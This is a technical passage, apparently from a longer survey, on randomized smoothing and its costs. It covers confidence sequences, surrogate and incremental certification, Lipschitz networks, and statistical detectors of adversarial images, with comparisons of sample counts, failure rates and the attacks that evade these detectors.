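If a test on 100,000 copies narrowly fails to prove r, the operator can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has already used the whole error budget.

A *confidence sequence* solves both problems. It gives an interval after every copy, and the probability that all of these intervals contain p_A is at least 1 − α. The operator can therefore stop or continue sampling at any time, for any reason. Voráček gives two ways to build such sequences in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*.

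The first way divides the total allowed error rate, α, among a series of intervals. It calculates an ordinary interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and gives the kth interval an error rate of α/(k(k + 1)). The rates are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds α, however long the sampling lasts. The method uses each interval until it calculates the next. Calculating a new interval after every copy would divide α among too many intervals and make them wider.

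The second way relies on an imaginary bettor, who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each copy will receive the chosen label. For every candidate value p there is a separate game, with odds that would be fair if p were the true probability. After H agreeing votes among t copies, the bettor estimates the probability as

q = (H + ½)/(t + 1),

and stakes a share q of the money on agreement and the rest on disagreement. Agreement multiplies the money by q/p, and disagreement multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α times the starting sum is at most α, a result known as Ville's inequality. At α = 0.001, the procedure rules out every p for which the bettor has reached 1,000 units. The stakes don't depend on p, so one set of votes settles all the games together.

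This flexibility requires few extra copies when the copies agree. The bettor needs 13 unanimous copies to rule out a tied vote, while PREDICT, which fixes its sample size in advance, needs 11. For a certified radius of 1σ, the bettor needs 55 and a fixed sample needs 40.

Voráček compared both sequences with the staged procedure on CIFAR-10, using σ = 1 and a single network. The table gives the average number of copies needed to decide whether an image reached the stated radius.

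| Radius tested | Staged procedure | Shrinking portions | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

At a radius of 0.5, the average time fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds. These averages depend strongly on the network. When Voráček trained the same architecture again and retested it, betting needed 2,206 copies at that radius, four times as many as before, and the staged procedure needed 4,150. Across both runs, the staged procedure used between 1.2 and 3.7 times as many copies as betting, so betting does seem to need fewer copies, though it is uncertain how many fewer.

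### Why the savings differ so much

A test of one radius ends quickly when p_A is far from the value the radius requires. A radius of 1σ requires a p_A of 84.1%. For this radius, the formula of Seferis and colleagues gives about 250 copies if p_A is 90%, 16,000 if it is 85% and 2.9 million if it is 84.2%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the copies. The averages in the tests above were low because most images were far from the threshold.

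Estimating the largest radius has no such early finish, because each extra copy raises the expected bound slightly. Voráček also ran the sequences until the interval for p_A was at most 0.01 wide. This took about 200,000 copies per image on average, twice the usual 100,000, whereas testing a radius of 0.5 with the same kind of network had taken 531. The staged approach took about 769,000. An interval three times as wide needed about 21,000 copies with either sequence.

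The saving can be small. In a 2026 comparison, Park and colleagues, whose own method replaces sampling with a trained network, tested two adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 10,000 passes. One used a pilot and a lookup table, and averaged 5,883 passes. The other drew copies in steps of 1,000 until it predicted that more would raise the radius by less than 1%, and averaged 7,281. Both certified 70.87% of images correctly, against 70.88% with the full sample. On three other datasets, the averages ranged from about 5,500 to 7,500 passes.

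The strict limit on lost radius explains much of this. These tests allowed each certificate a 25% chance of error. At that rate, an input with p_A = 0.9 needs about 2,200 copies to come within 1% of the radius that 10,000 copies would certify. An input whose copies all get the same label needs about 8,700, and many inputs are like this when the classifier is good.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Neither method was a true confidence sequence, because each used the votes to decide when to stop and then calculated an ordinary bound. The averages also disagree with other numbers in the same paper. Park and colleagues list how many inputs it takes for their own method to need less computation than each of these two, and by their formula those numbers correspond to about 2,400 and 2,800 passes. The savings would then be about fourfold instead of less than twofold, which is still far below 55-fold.

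### Tighter intervals

A tighter confidence interval certifies a larger radius from the same votes, so a smaller sample can reach the same radius. The Clopper-Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary because n copies can give only n + 1 different counts, which leaves its actual error rate below the chosen rate α for most values of p_A. When p_A is above α^(1/n), its error rate is zero.

Voráček removes this waste with a random number W between 0 and 1, and solves

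P( Binomial(n, p) > k ) + W·P( Binomial(n, p) = k ) = α

for p. The bound then has an error rate of exactly α, and no valid bound can do better on average. For 100 unanimous copies and W = ½, the radius rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ, which would otherwise take about 11% more copies. The disadvantage is that two people with identical votes can report different radii. Anyone who redraws W until the answer looks good also loses the guarantee, so an auditor would have to control the random number.

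Another improvement takes the runner-up class into account. A direct estimate of the runner-up's probability p_B gives the radius

(σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

When the top class has a probability of 40% and the runner-up 10%, CERTIFY abstains, but this radius approaches 0.51σ as the sample grows. The runner-up is unknown in advance, so the procedure has to bound every class that might be it. Splitting α = 0.001 equally among ImageNet's 1,000 classes leaves an error rate of one in a million for each.

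*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the number of copies needed by grouping the classes after a first sample. The top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and all the other classes share a third. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, the method takes classes out of it and bounds them separately. With three groups, each bound has an error rate of α/3, and an input with nearly unanimous votes needs about 42% fewer copies than with the equal split to reach the same ceiling.

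The same 2025 paper disputes an earlier shortcut by Voráček, who divided the budget between only the top class and the runner-up and reported that the average radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.50 to 0.61. It argues that this division breaks the Bonferroni correction, and gives a counterexample. If that is right, the guarantee behind the 0.61 figure is weaker than stated. The objection doesn't affect confidence sequences that follow a single class chosen beforehand.

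### The slowest inputs

These figures are all averages, and the worst case for each is still at or above the cap. In the staged test with consistency training and a target of 0.25, the average was 2,952 copies, including the 100 used to choose the class. The 1.8% of images that reached the last stage needed 131,200 copies each, 31% more than CERTIFY uses, and accounted for more than 70% of the computation. At the 0.15 milliseconds per copy that Cohen and colleagues measured for small pictures, the average image would take 0.44 seconds and the slowest nearly 20.

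If 1.8% of inputs run to the end, the 99.9th-percentile latency that MLPerf Automotive uses is the full running time, and the 34-fold average saving doesn't reduce it. At 30 frames per second, about one frame every two seconds would run to the end. These frames would probably come in clusters, since neighbouring frames look alike. An attacker could also craft inputs that always run to the end.

Confidence sequences have no last stage, so an input close to the threshold could keep the sampling running indefinitely. The operator has to cap the number of copies and have the system abstain when it reaches the cap. In a live system, the deadline determines that cap, and early stopping can't increase the radius that can be proved with so few copies.

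Stopping early does improve throughput. A server that certifies a long queue of images can fill each batch with copies of whichever images are still undecided, as Voráček did, so its total work depends on the average number of copies needed per image. A camera that processes one frame at a time benefits less. If its chip runs 30 copies together, stopping after 13 saves nothing, because the other 17 have already run. If the copies run one after another, stopping at 13 frees more than half the time for other tasks, but the system must still reserve enough time for all 30.

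## Doing the sampling in advance

Early stopping still runs noisy copies of each live input, but another approach does the sampling before the system goes live. The operator runs thousands of noisy copies of each training image through the base model and stores each class's share of the votes. A second network, the *surrogate*, then learns to predict those shares from the clean image alone. It needs one forward pass per live input, and its output replaces the vote count in the formula for the radius.

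This can work because similar images tend to have similar votes. But CERTIFY draws a full set of new samples for every image, even if it has already certified thousands like it.

### Accelerated Smoothing

Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) made the first attempt in *Accelerated Smoothing*. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and trained surrogates of three sizes to minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The sampling took 180 to 190 hours, and the training took 15 to 70 minutes.

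To certify a new image, their method takes four steps.

1. Run 100 real noisy copies through the base model and pick the class with PREDICT.
2. Run the surrogate once and multiply its predicted shares by 100,000, which gives an imaginary vote count.
3. Abstain if the surrogate's top class differs from the class in step 1.
4. Otherwise, apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the imaginary count and calculate the radius as CERTIFY would.

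The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, with the smallest surrogate.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies | 63.2% | 43.1% | 25.1% | 11,462 ms |
| 100 copies | 50.8% | 0% | 0% | 39 ms |
| Surrogate | 58.5% | 42.3% | 20.6% | 18 ms |

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a speed-up of nearly 600 times. Most of the remaining 18 milliseconds is probably spent processing the 100 real copies in step 1. If the 39-millisecond certificate also used 100 copies to choose the class, as CERTIFY normally does, 100 copies take about 20 milliseconds on that hardware.

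Step 4 is flawed because the Clopper-Pearson bound accounts only for random sampling error, and the surrogate's count involves no random sample. Its errors come from imperfect learning. On roughly 19% to 23% of the test images, the surrogate gave a larger radius than 100,000 real copies did, by an average of 27% to 37%. A sampled radius is slightly too small, but only by one or two percent at these radii, so most of the excess must be the surrogate's error.

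Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method lacks a mathematical justification. They still choose the class by the real vote and use the surrogate only for the radius.

### How RRISE trains its surrogate

RRISE, the 2026 method of Park and colleagues, tries to supply the missing guarantee. Its training targets are the same kind of stored vote shares, with 10,000 noisy copies per training image in the main experiments. The loss is the cross-entropy between the stored shares p̂ and the surrogate's output q,

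−Σₖ p̂ₖ log qₖ(x),

which is smallest when the two distributions match. The surrogate starts as an exact copy of the base model, and training changes only its last layer, the one that turns internal features into class probabilities. The base model has already learnt to cope with noise, so the surrogate inherits features that suit the task.

Park and colleagues prefer cross-entropy because it is linear in the stored shares, so random errors in the shares cancel out on average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is curved, so the same errors leave a small bias, of order 1/n for n copies. They report that RRISE's certified accuracy is 1.23 to 1.91 times that of the older surrogate on two harder datasets, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and CIFAR-100 (very small photographs in 100 classes).

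Most of that gap seems to come from the starting weights rather than the loss. The older surrogate started from random weights and scored 17.8% on CIFAR-100. When Park and colleagues started it from the base model, it scored 40.0%, above RRISE's 33.9%. RRISE fell to 24.2% when they trained it from random weights. The loss may still matter for the radius, because even when started from the base model, the older surrogate overestimated the winning class's probability by much more than RRISE did.

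### The conformal offset

A surrogate's top probability, q_A, may be higher than the true probability under noise, which would make the radius too large. RRISE corrects for this with *conformal calibration*, which measures a predictor's errors on fresh examples and uses them to bound its errors on later ones. The operator runs this calibration once, before deployment.

1. Take M calibration inputs that played no part in training the surrogate.
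2. For each one, note the surrogate's chosen class and its probability q_A.
3. Run noisy copies through the base model and calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true probability of that class, with an error rate of β.
4. Subtract the lower bound from q_A. The difference is the surrogate's overestimate for that input.
5. Sort the M differences and set δ to the one in position ⌈(M + 1)(1 − γ)⌉, or to zero if that difference is negative.

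With 1,000 calibration inputs and γ = 0.249, δ is the 752nd smallest difference, so about a quarter of the calibration inputs have a larger one. On a live input, the system runs the surrogate once and reports the radius

σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

If q_A − δ is ½ or less, the input gets no certificate. For example, the radius is 0.37 when σ = 0.25, q_A = 0.95 and δ = 0.02.

The central proposition states that, for a new input x,

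P( p_A(x) ≥ q_A(x) − δ ) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

The proof assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the base model, surrogate and noise level stay fixed. If noisy copies of the new input were also run, its overestimate would be one more draw of the same kind as the M already measured, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The Clopper-Pearson bound fails with probability at most β, so the total failure rate is at most β + γ.

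A corollary is that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier return the same class if the bound holds and q_A − δ is above ½. The surrogate's class then has more than half of the probability under noise, so no other class can have more.

### Results and running costs

Park and colleagues compared RRISE with a sampled vote of 10,000 copies on four datasets. FashionMNIST, the easiest, consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The last column shows the number of live queries after which RRISE has used less computation in total than the sampled vote.

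| Dataset | RRISE | 10,000 copies | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.44% | 87.63% | 60,012 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.26% | 70.88% | 50,010 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33.91% | 34.75% | 50,009 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.43% | 27.98% | 100,022 |

The largest gap in accuracy is 0.84 percentage points, which probably reflects how often the surrogate picks the right class. The percentages are labelled as certified accuracy at radius zero, meaning correct answers with any positive radius, but they look like ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, RRISE scores the same 33.91% when a stricter failure rate raises δ to 0.76. Even a surrogate with q_A = 1 would then have q_A − δ = 0.24, so no image could get a certificate and the certified accuracy should be zero.

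The distribution of radii is better evidence. On CIFAR-10, 82% of certified inputs had a radius above 0.175 with either method. On CIFAR-100, where the noise level was 0.1, 51% had a radius above 0.0875 with RRISE and 73% with sampling.

Storing the votes for 50,000 training images takes 500 million forward passes, and each live query then saves 9,999, so storing them breaks even after about as many queries as there are training images. A camera at 30 frames per second would reach 50,000 queries in 28 minutes. Park and colleagues' figures for training compute imply that they counted each batch of 512 images as a single pass, but counting every image would add only about 4% on CIFAR-10.

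Adaptive sampling already uses fewer copies, so RRISE needs more queries to break even against it. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues give break-even points of about 210,000 and 180,000 queries against two adaptive methods. These are the figures that did not fit the reported averages. They match the versions of the two methods that accept a 5% loss of radius. For the versions that accept a 1% loss, the formula gives about 85,000 and 69,000 queries.

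None of these datasets has full-size photographs. ImageNet does, and it has about 1.28 million training images. At 1.1 milliseconds per copy, processing 10,000 copies of each image would take about 3,900 hours on one card. Fewer copies may be enough for easy data. On CIFAR-10, targets from 500 copies gave almost the same accuracy and radii as targets from 10,000. On CIFAR-100, targets from 500 copies gave similar accuracy, but no certified radius exceeded 0.0875.

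### Stricter failure rates

All the results above, for both sampling and RRISE, allow a total failure rate of 25%, whereas the usual rate for smoothing is 0.1%. Reducing the rate does little harm with sampling, as the earlier formula for the radius showed, but much more with a surrogate, because δ then has to cover the surrogate's worst errors.

Park and colleagues report δ for three stricter rates. The table gives δ and, in brackets, σΦ⁻¹(1 − δ), the largest radius that even a fully confident surrogate could certify.

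| Dataset | σ | 25% failure | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 (0.37) | 0.28 (0.15) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.02 (0.51) | 0.14 (0.27) | 0.22 (0.19) | 0.40 (0.06) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 0.16 (0.10) | 0.44 (0.02) | 0.57 (none) | 0.76 (none) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.33 (0.04) | 0.45 (0.01) | 0.66 (none) |

At a 1% failure rate, RRISE can certify nothing on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, and a radius of at most 0.06 on CIFAR-10. Sampling could certify a slightly larger radius, 0.08, at the same failure rate with ten noisy copies, if they all agreed. At a 25% failure rate, RRISE can certify a radius of up to 0.51, which sampling could match with about 70 unanimous copies. So for inputs on which the copies agree, the surrogate replaces tens of forward passes rather than 10,000.

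A better surrogate might have a smaller δ. When Park and colleagues retrained every layer instead of only the last one, δ on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.16 to 0.00 at the 25% rate. They report results at stricter rates only for the version with just the last layer retrained, so it's unclear how much of this improvement would remain at 1%.

A failure rate of 0.1% would also need more calibration data. 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set provides 1,000 calibration inputs, but the formula sets δ to the 1,001st smallest difference, which does not exist. If β and γ shared the budget equally, the operator would need at least 2,000 inputs, and δ would then be about as large as the worst error among them.

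The failure rate is also an average over all inputs, including those that get no certificate. If half of the inputs get a positive radius, up to half of those certificates could be wrong at an overall failure rate of 25%. Sampling gives a stronger guarantee because its error rate applies to each input separately.

A smaller weakness is that Park and colleagues set δ using a tenth of the test images and then included those images in the final scores. This probably made little difference, since δ is a single number.

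### What an attacker can do to the surrogate

The calibration assumes that live inputs resemble the calibration set. Park and colleagues list this among their method's limitations, along with the computation needed for the initial sampling, the restriction to one noise level per dataset and the lack of tests outside image classification. They suggest monitoring the system or recalibrating it when conditions change, which is reasonable for a change of season or camera, but an attacker chooses inputs because the model handles them badly. The experiments do not include attacks on the surrogate, so the rest of this argument is inference from the proof.

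Suppose a clean image x has a valid certificate, and an attacker changes it to x′ within the certified radius. The smoothed classifier returns the same class for both. But RRISE returns the surrogate's answer, and the certificate does not guarantee that this answer stays the same. The corollary relates the surrogate to the smoothed classifier only for inputs drawn in the same way as the calibration set, and x′ is not such an input.

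The attacker could therefore look for an x′ at which the surrogate is confident and wrong, and the system might then attach a positive radius to the wrong class. The search would also take little compute, because the surrogate is an ordinary network without randomness, so each step needs about one forward pass and no averaging over noise.

A sampled certificate does not have this weakness, because the defence draws its noise after the attacker has fixed the input, and the error rate depends only on that noise. The surrogate seems better suited to offline work, such as estimating how robust a new model is on ordinary images.

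### Checking the surrogate with real copies

Running a few real noisy copies could restore part of the guarantee on live inputs. The surrogate predicts a class, and the system then runs n fresh noisy copies through the base model. If the base model assigns every copy to that class, the usual lower bound for a unanimous vote applies, regardless of who chose the input. At α = 0.001, ten copies put the bound just above ½, which is enough to confirm that the surrogate and the smoothed classifier give the same answer. At 1.1 milliseconds each, ten copies take 11 milliseconds and could fit between two frames of a 30-frame-per-second camera.

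Confirming the radius is harder, because a radius of 2σ takes about 300 copies, all classified the same way, whether or not a surrogate predicted it beforehand. The prediction suggests which radius to test, but it saves only the copies that CERTIFY uses to pick a class.

A small check would still catch large errors. If the surrogate gives a class a probability of 99% and the true probability is 50%, ten copies will include at least one disagreement 99.9% of the time. If the true probability is 90%, all ten will agree about 35% of the time, and the system would then accept a radius of 2.3σ when the true one is 1.3σ. The 100 copies in Accelerated Smoothing would almost always include a disagreement in that case, but its procedure checks only which class wins, not the size of the majority.

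### Reusing votes after a model changes

Operators often compress a network before installing it on a small device, for example by quantising it (storing its weights with fewer digits) or pruning it (removing the least important weights). The old certificates no longer apply to the compressed network. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the original votes to certify the new version with fewer noisy copies.

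While certifying the original network, their method stores the lower bound on p_A, the base model's prediction on each copy, and the random seeds that produced the noise. It then certifies the compressed network on the same image in three steps.

1. Recreate some of the noisy copies from the seeds and run them through the compressed network.
2. Count how often its answer differs from the stored one, and calculate an upper bound ζ on the probability of a difference.
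3. Report the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A − ζ), using the stored lower bound for p_A.

The subtraction is safe because it assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement takes a vote from the top class. Either bound can fail, so their error rates add.

This saves copies because compressed networks rarely disagree with the original, and a probability near zero takes far fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. Ugare and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples if it is 5% and 216,900 if it is 50%. With 1,000 copies per image, the average ζ was 0.009 for a CIFAR-10 network quantised to 8-bit numbers.

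For an input with p_A = 0.9, the original 100,000 copies give a proven radius of 1.27σ. With ζ = 0.009, 1,000 new copies give a proven radius of 1.22σ for the compressed network, compared with 1.13σ for 1,000 copies from scratch. When p_A is close to 1, subtracting ζ reduces the radius too much, so the method samples from scratch instead of using the stored votes.

In the best case, the time to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images to the same average radius fell from 2.91 hours to 0.71, a speed-up of 4.1 times. On ImageNet the speed-up was 1.24 to 1.33 times, and the faster of those runs still took 22 hours. Average speed-ups across three types of quantisation ranged from 1.14 to 3.02 times. Pruning gave smaller speed-ups, because removing more weights causes more disagreements. At two of the three noise levels, certifying the ImageNet network with 20% of its weights removed took longer than starting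 again (a speed-up of 0.87 times).

These figures exclude the time spent certifying the original network. The method also needs stored votes for the exact image, so it helps developers who test many versions of a network on the same images but doesn't help with new frames from a camera.

A surrogate faces a similar problem when the base model changes, since its training targets describe the old model, but the operator may not have to retrain it. RRISE's proposition holds for any fixed surrogate, even one trained on a different base model, as long as the calibration uses the new base model. Recalibrating with 1,000 images and 10,000 copies of each would take 10 million passes, a fiftieth of the number used to produce the CIFAR-10 targets. If the compressed model behaves much like the original, δ should grow only a little.

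### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another way to avoid live sampling is to build a network whose output cannot change much when its input changes slightly. A function has a *Lipschitz constant* L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L·d. For a classifier with this property, the scores from one ordinary forward pass are enough to calculate a certified radius.

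Suppose the top class has score F_A and the runner-up F_B. The attacker can lower one score and raise the other, and the gap between them shrinks by at most √2·L·d. The answer therefore cannot change within a radius of

(F_A − F_B) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the radius is 0.49. The calculation involves no noise and has no failure rate. The certificate also holds for inputs chosen by an attacker, because it describes the same network that gives the answer.

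It is difficult to keep L small without losing accuracy. A simple bound on L for a whole network is the product of its layers' constants. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the product is about a million and the certified radius is too small to be useful. Designers of *Lipschitz networks* therefore restrict every layer so that it cannot stretch distances, for example by using matrices that only rotate or reflect their input. These restrictions limit what the network can learn. An operator also has to train a new network, whereas smoothing can be applied to an existing one if it is accurate on noisy inputs.

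In 2024, Bhardwaj and colleagues listed poor scaling and strict limits on architecture among the weaknesses of such methods. *LipNeXt* has since extended the approach to networks with more than a billion parameters, so scaling is now less of an obstacle.

Accuracy needs to be compared at the same radius. Work on Lipschitz networks often tests CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, while work on smoothing usually starts at 0.25. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran standard smoothing, the best of four noise levels certified 63.2% of images at a radius of 0.25, 43.1% at 0.5 and 23.2% at 1. Each certificate took more than 11 seconds. A Lipschitz network that came close to these percentages would be the better choice for a live system that needs a certificate for every input.

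## Detecting attacks with repeated statistical tests

A detector only has to flag an altered input, not classify it correctly. This can work because an attack's alteration is tuned to one specific image and network, so small random changes to either tend to spoil its effect. Such changes usually affect the network's output less when the input is harmless. Three well-known detectors measure this sensitivity in different ways, using from three to at least 769 forward passes per input.

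### Disagreement between runs with dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network on each run during training, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally off after training. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) left it on and measured how much the output changed from run to run.

1. Run the input through the network 50 times, each time switching off every unit in certain layers with a probability of one half.
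2. Record the class probabilities ŷᵢ from each run and calculate their average, ȳ.
3. Calculate the variance U = (1/50) Σᵢ ŷᵢᵀŷᵢ − ȳᵀȳ.
4. Flag the input if U is above a threshold.

U is 0 if all 50 runs agree exactly, and 0.5 if half are certain of one class and half of another.

The full detector also measures how close the network's internal features for the input are to those of training images from the predicted class. This takes one ordinary pass, which also provides the classification, bringing the total to 51 passes. At 1.1 milliseconds per pass, the figure for the original ImageNet certificates, they would take 56 milliseconds. An efficient version could be much faster because these networks apply dropout only near the end, so the earlier layers, which give the same output every time, need to run only once.

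Feinman and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random harmless one. The full detector reached 92.6% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with the CIFAR-10 AUC and a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 20% of attacks.

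The variance also depends on when the attack stops. Feinman and colleagues tested an attack that changes the image in small steps until the network's answer changes. On CIFAR-10, this raised the variance for 83% of images. When the attack continued well past that point, the variance rose for only 4%, presumably because the network had become confident in the wrong class. The feature measure still reacted to nearly all of these images, but an attacker who knows about both measures can design an attack to evade both. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) cites a study by Carlini and Wagner in which an attack fooled the dropout defence on CIFAR-10 98% of the time. Of the ten defences Carlini and Wagner examined, this was the only one they did not consider completely broken.

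### Comparison with simplified copies

A detector can also make fixed changes instead of random ones. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify the image and check whether the base model's output changes. For colour images they make three copies:

- one stores each colour value with 5 bits instead of 8, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256
- one replaces each pixel with the median of a two-by-two window
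- one replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches nearby.

If g(x) is the list of class probabilities for the original and g(xⱼ) the list for copy j, the score is

s(x) = maxⱼ ‖g(x) − g(xⱼ)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences for whichever copy differs most. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when the model is certain of one class before and a different one after. The detector flags CIFAR-10 images with a score above 1.14. It needs four forward passes for a colour image and three for a handwritten digit, which has only two simplified copies. Four passes take 4.4 milliseconds at 1.1 milliseconds each, plus the time to make the copies, so this detector could plausibly fit between two video frames.

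The detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST with a false-positive rate of 4.0%, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 with 4.9%, and 85.9% on ImageNet with 8.3%. Xu and colleagues had aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but they set each threshold on only a few hundred harmless images, which may explain why the rate on ImageNet was higher. The detection rates are averages, and they varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught nearly all the images from a slow, careful attack but 21% of those from the single-step method behind the panda example.

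Reducing the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% lowered the detection rate to 61.9%. More forward passes would not have prevented this, because simplifying the same image in the same way always gives the same score.

Xu and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knows how it works, but only on MNIST. With no limit on how much the image could change, 68% of attempts succeeded, though many of the images were no longer recognisable. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the full range, the success rate was 1%. Choosing the cut-off between black and white at random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, without any extra passes. An attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%.

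### The log-odds test

The test by Roth and colleagues uses the base model's *logits*, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If f_y is the logit for class y, the log-odds of another class z against y are

f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) − f_y(x),

which is negative when the model prefers y. The test measures how far noise moves this number.

1. Run the input x once and note the predicted class y.
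2. Add random noise η, run the model again, and calculate the shift for every other class z: g_{y,z}(x, η) = f_{y,z}(x + η) − f_{y,z}(x).
3. Standardise each shift as (g_{y,z} − μ_{y,z}) / s_{y,z}, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of that shift over clean training images of class y and many draws of noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise and average the results to get ḡ_{y,z}(x).
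5. Flag the input if ḡ_{y,z}(x) is at or above the threshold τ_{y,z} for at least one class z.

For example, suppose an attack makes the model classify a cat as a dog, with logits of 10 for dog and 6 for cat. Noise changes them to 8 and 6.5, so the log-odds of cat against dog move from −4 to −1.5, a shift of 2.5. If clean pictures of dogs shift by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is 4, which is very unusual. The model still classifies the noisy copy as a dog, so a majority vote over such copies would have missed the attack. In their own data, Roth and colleagues found that noise raised the probability of the true class, but typically not enough to make it the most likely class.

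Standardising matters because some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. Each pair has its own threshold, so ten classes need 90 thresholds and ImageNet's thousand classes need 999,000. Roth and colleagues used held-out clean and attacked images to choose the thresholds that detected the most attacks while keeping false positives below 1%. They raised this limit to 5% in their tests with unfamiliar or defence-aware attacks.

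The appendix specifies 256 draws for each combination of noise type and magnitude. The noise types are uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian, and the final verdict is a majority vote over the noise sources. Even with a single magnitude per type, the test needs 768 noisy passes and one clean one, which take about 0.85 seconds at 1.1 milliseconds each. Roth and colleagues say that the time grows linearly with the number of draws and that the other steps add almost no time. They also report that using only the best combination, with fewer draws, made the test about ten times faster without a large loss of performance.

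The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary attack and for the authors' own attack against the detector.

| Base model | False positives | Ordinary attack detected | False positives, looser thresholds | Defence-aware attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% | 2.8% | 75.5% |
| 4-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% |

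On ImageNet, the test detected 99.6% to 99.9% of ordinary attacks, with false-positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Detection stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 attack steps, whereas running the attack for longer defeats the dropout variance.

The defence-aware attack uses expectation over transformation with 100 noisy copies per step, so 20 steps need 2,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The forward passes alone are at most 2.6 times the number the detector runs on every input. The share of attacks that the WideResNet detector missed still rose from 0.9% to 28.6%, even though the looser thresholds flagged many more clean images. Later independent evaluations found the log-odds test weaker still. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) evaluated nine recent defences, including this test, and concluded that seven of them improved security by less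 than 25%.

Roth and colleagues also use the shifts to predict the true class of a flagged image, which allows a comparison with adversarial training. Under the defence-aware attack, the corrected WideResNet classified 56.0% of images correctly. An adversarially trained WideResNet, using one pass per image, scored 55.2% under a standard attack with full access to the network. The adversarially trained model was less accurate on clean images (87.3% against 91.7%), and on the two smaller networks the detector led by 12 and 16 percentage points under attack. For the largest network, though, even the paper's own figures show that hundreds of extra passes added almost no robustness beyond that of adversarial training.

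### How many draws a test needs

A simple model gives the number of draws. Suppose that each draw gives a value with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 0 for harmless inputs and d for attacked ones. The average of n draws has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 1% false positives, the threshold has to be 2.33/√n above 0. For 99% detection, it has to be 2.33/√n below d. Both are possible only if d is at least 4.65/√n, so

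n ≈ (4.65/d)².

For other error rates, the 4.65 becomes the sum of the two corresponding numbers of standard deviations. The table gives the draws needed for 99% detection at three false-positive rates. The last rate, one in 108,000, equals one false alarm per hour at 30 frames per second.

| Difference d | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 108,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 87 | 118 | 175 |
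| 0.25 | 347 | 470 | 699 |

Halving the difference between the two groups quadruples the number of draws needed, whereas reducing the false-positive rate about a thousandfold only doubles it. Tests that compare many classes need somewhat more draws. With ten classes, the log-odds test checks nine shifts, and any of them can cause a false positive. If the allowed 1% false-positive rate is divided equally among them, the number of draws needed for d = 1 rises from 22 to about 29.

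This analysis assumes that only the noise varies, so all harmless inputs share one mean and all attacked inputs share a higher one. Real images also differ from each other, and a blurred or unusual photograph may react strongly to noise without any attack. More draws give a better estimate of how each image reacts, but they don't reduce the differences between images, so the test may still flag a harmless one.

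If the means within each group have a standard deviation of r, the requirement becomes

r² + 1/n ≤ (d/4.65)².

For d = 1, this takes 28 draws when r = 0.1 and about 160 when r = 0.2. When r is above 0.215, no number of draws is enough. At r = 0.3, even a test with unlimited draws detects only 84% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Differences between images may already have been the main source of error in the log-odds experiments. If only the noise varied, 256 draws would be enough for any d above 0.29, yet the detector for the 7-layer network missed 5% of ordinary attacks. Such differences would also explain why Roth and colleagues could reduce the draws with little loss. An operator can check by doubling the draws on a test set. If the error rates barely change, the extra passes are unnecessary.

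### Stopping a test early

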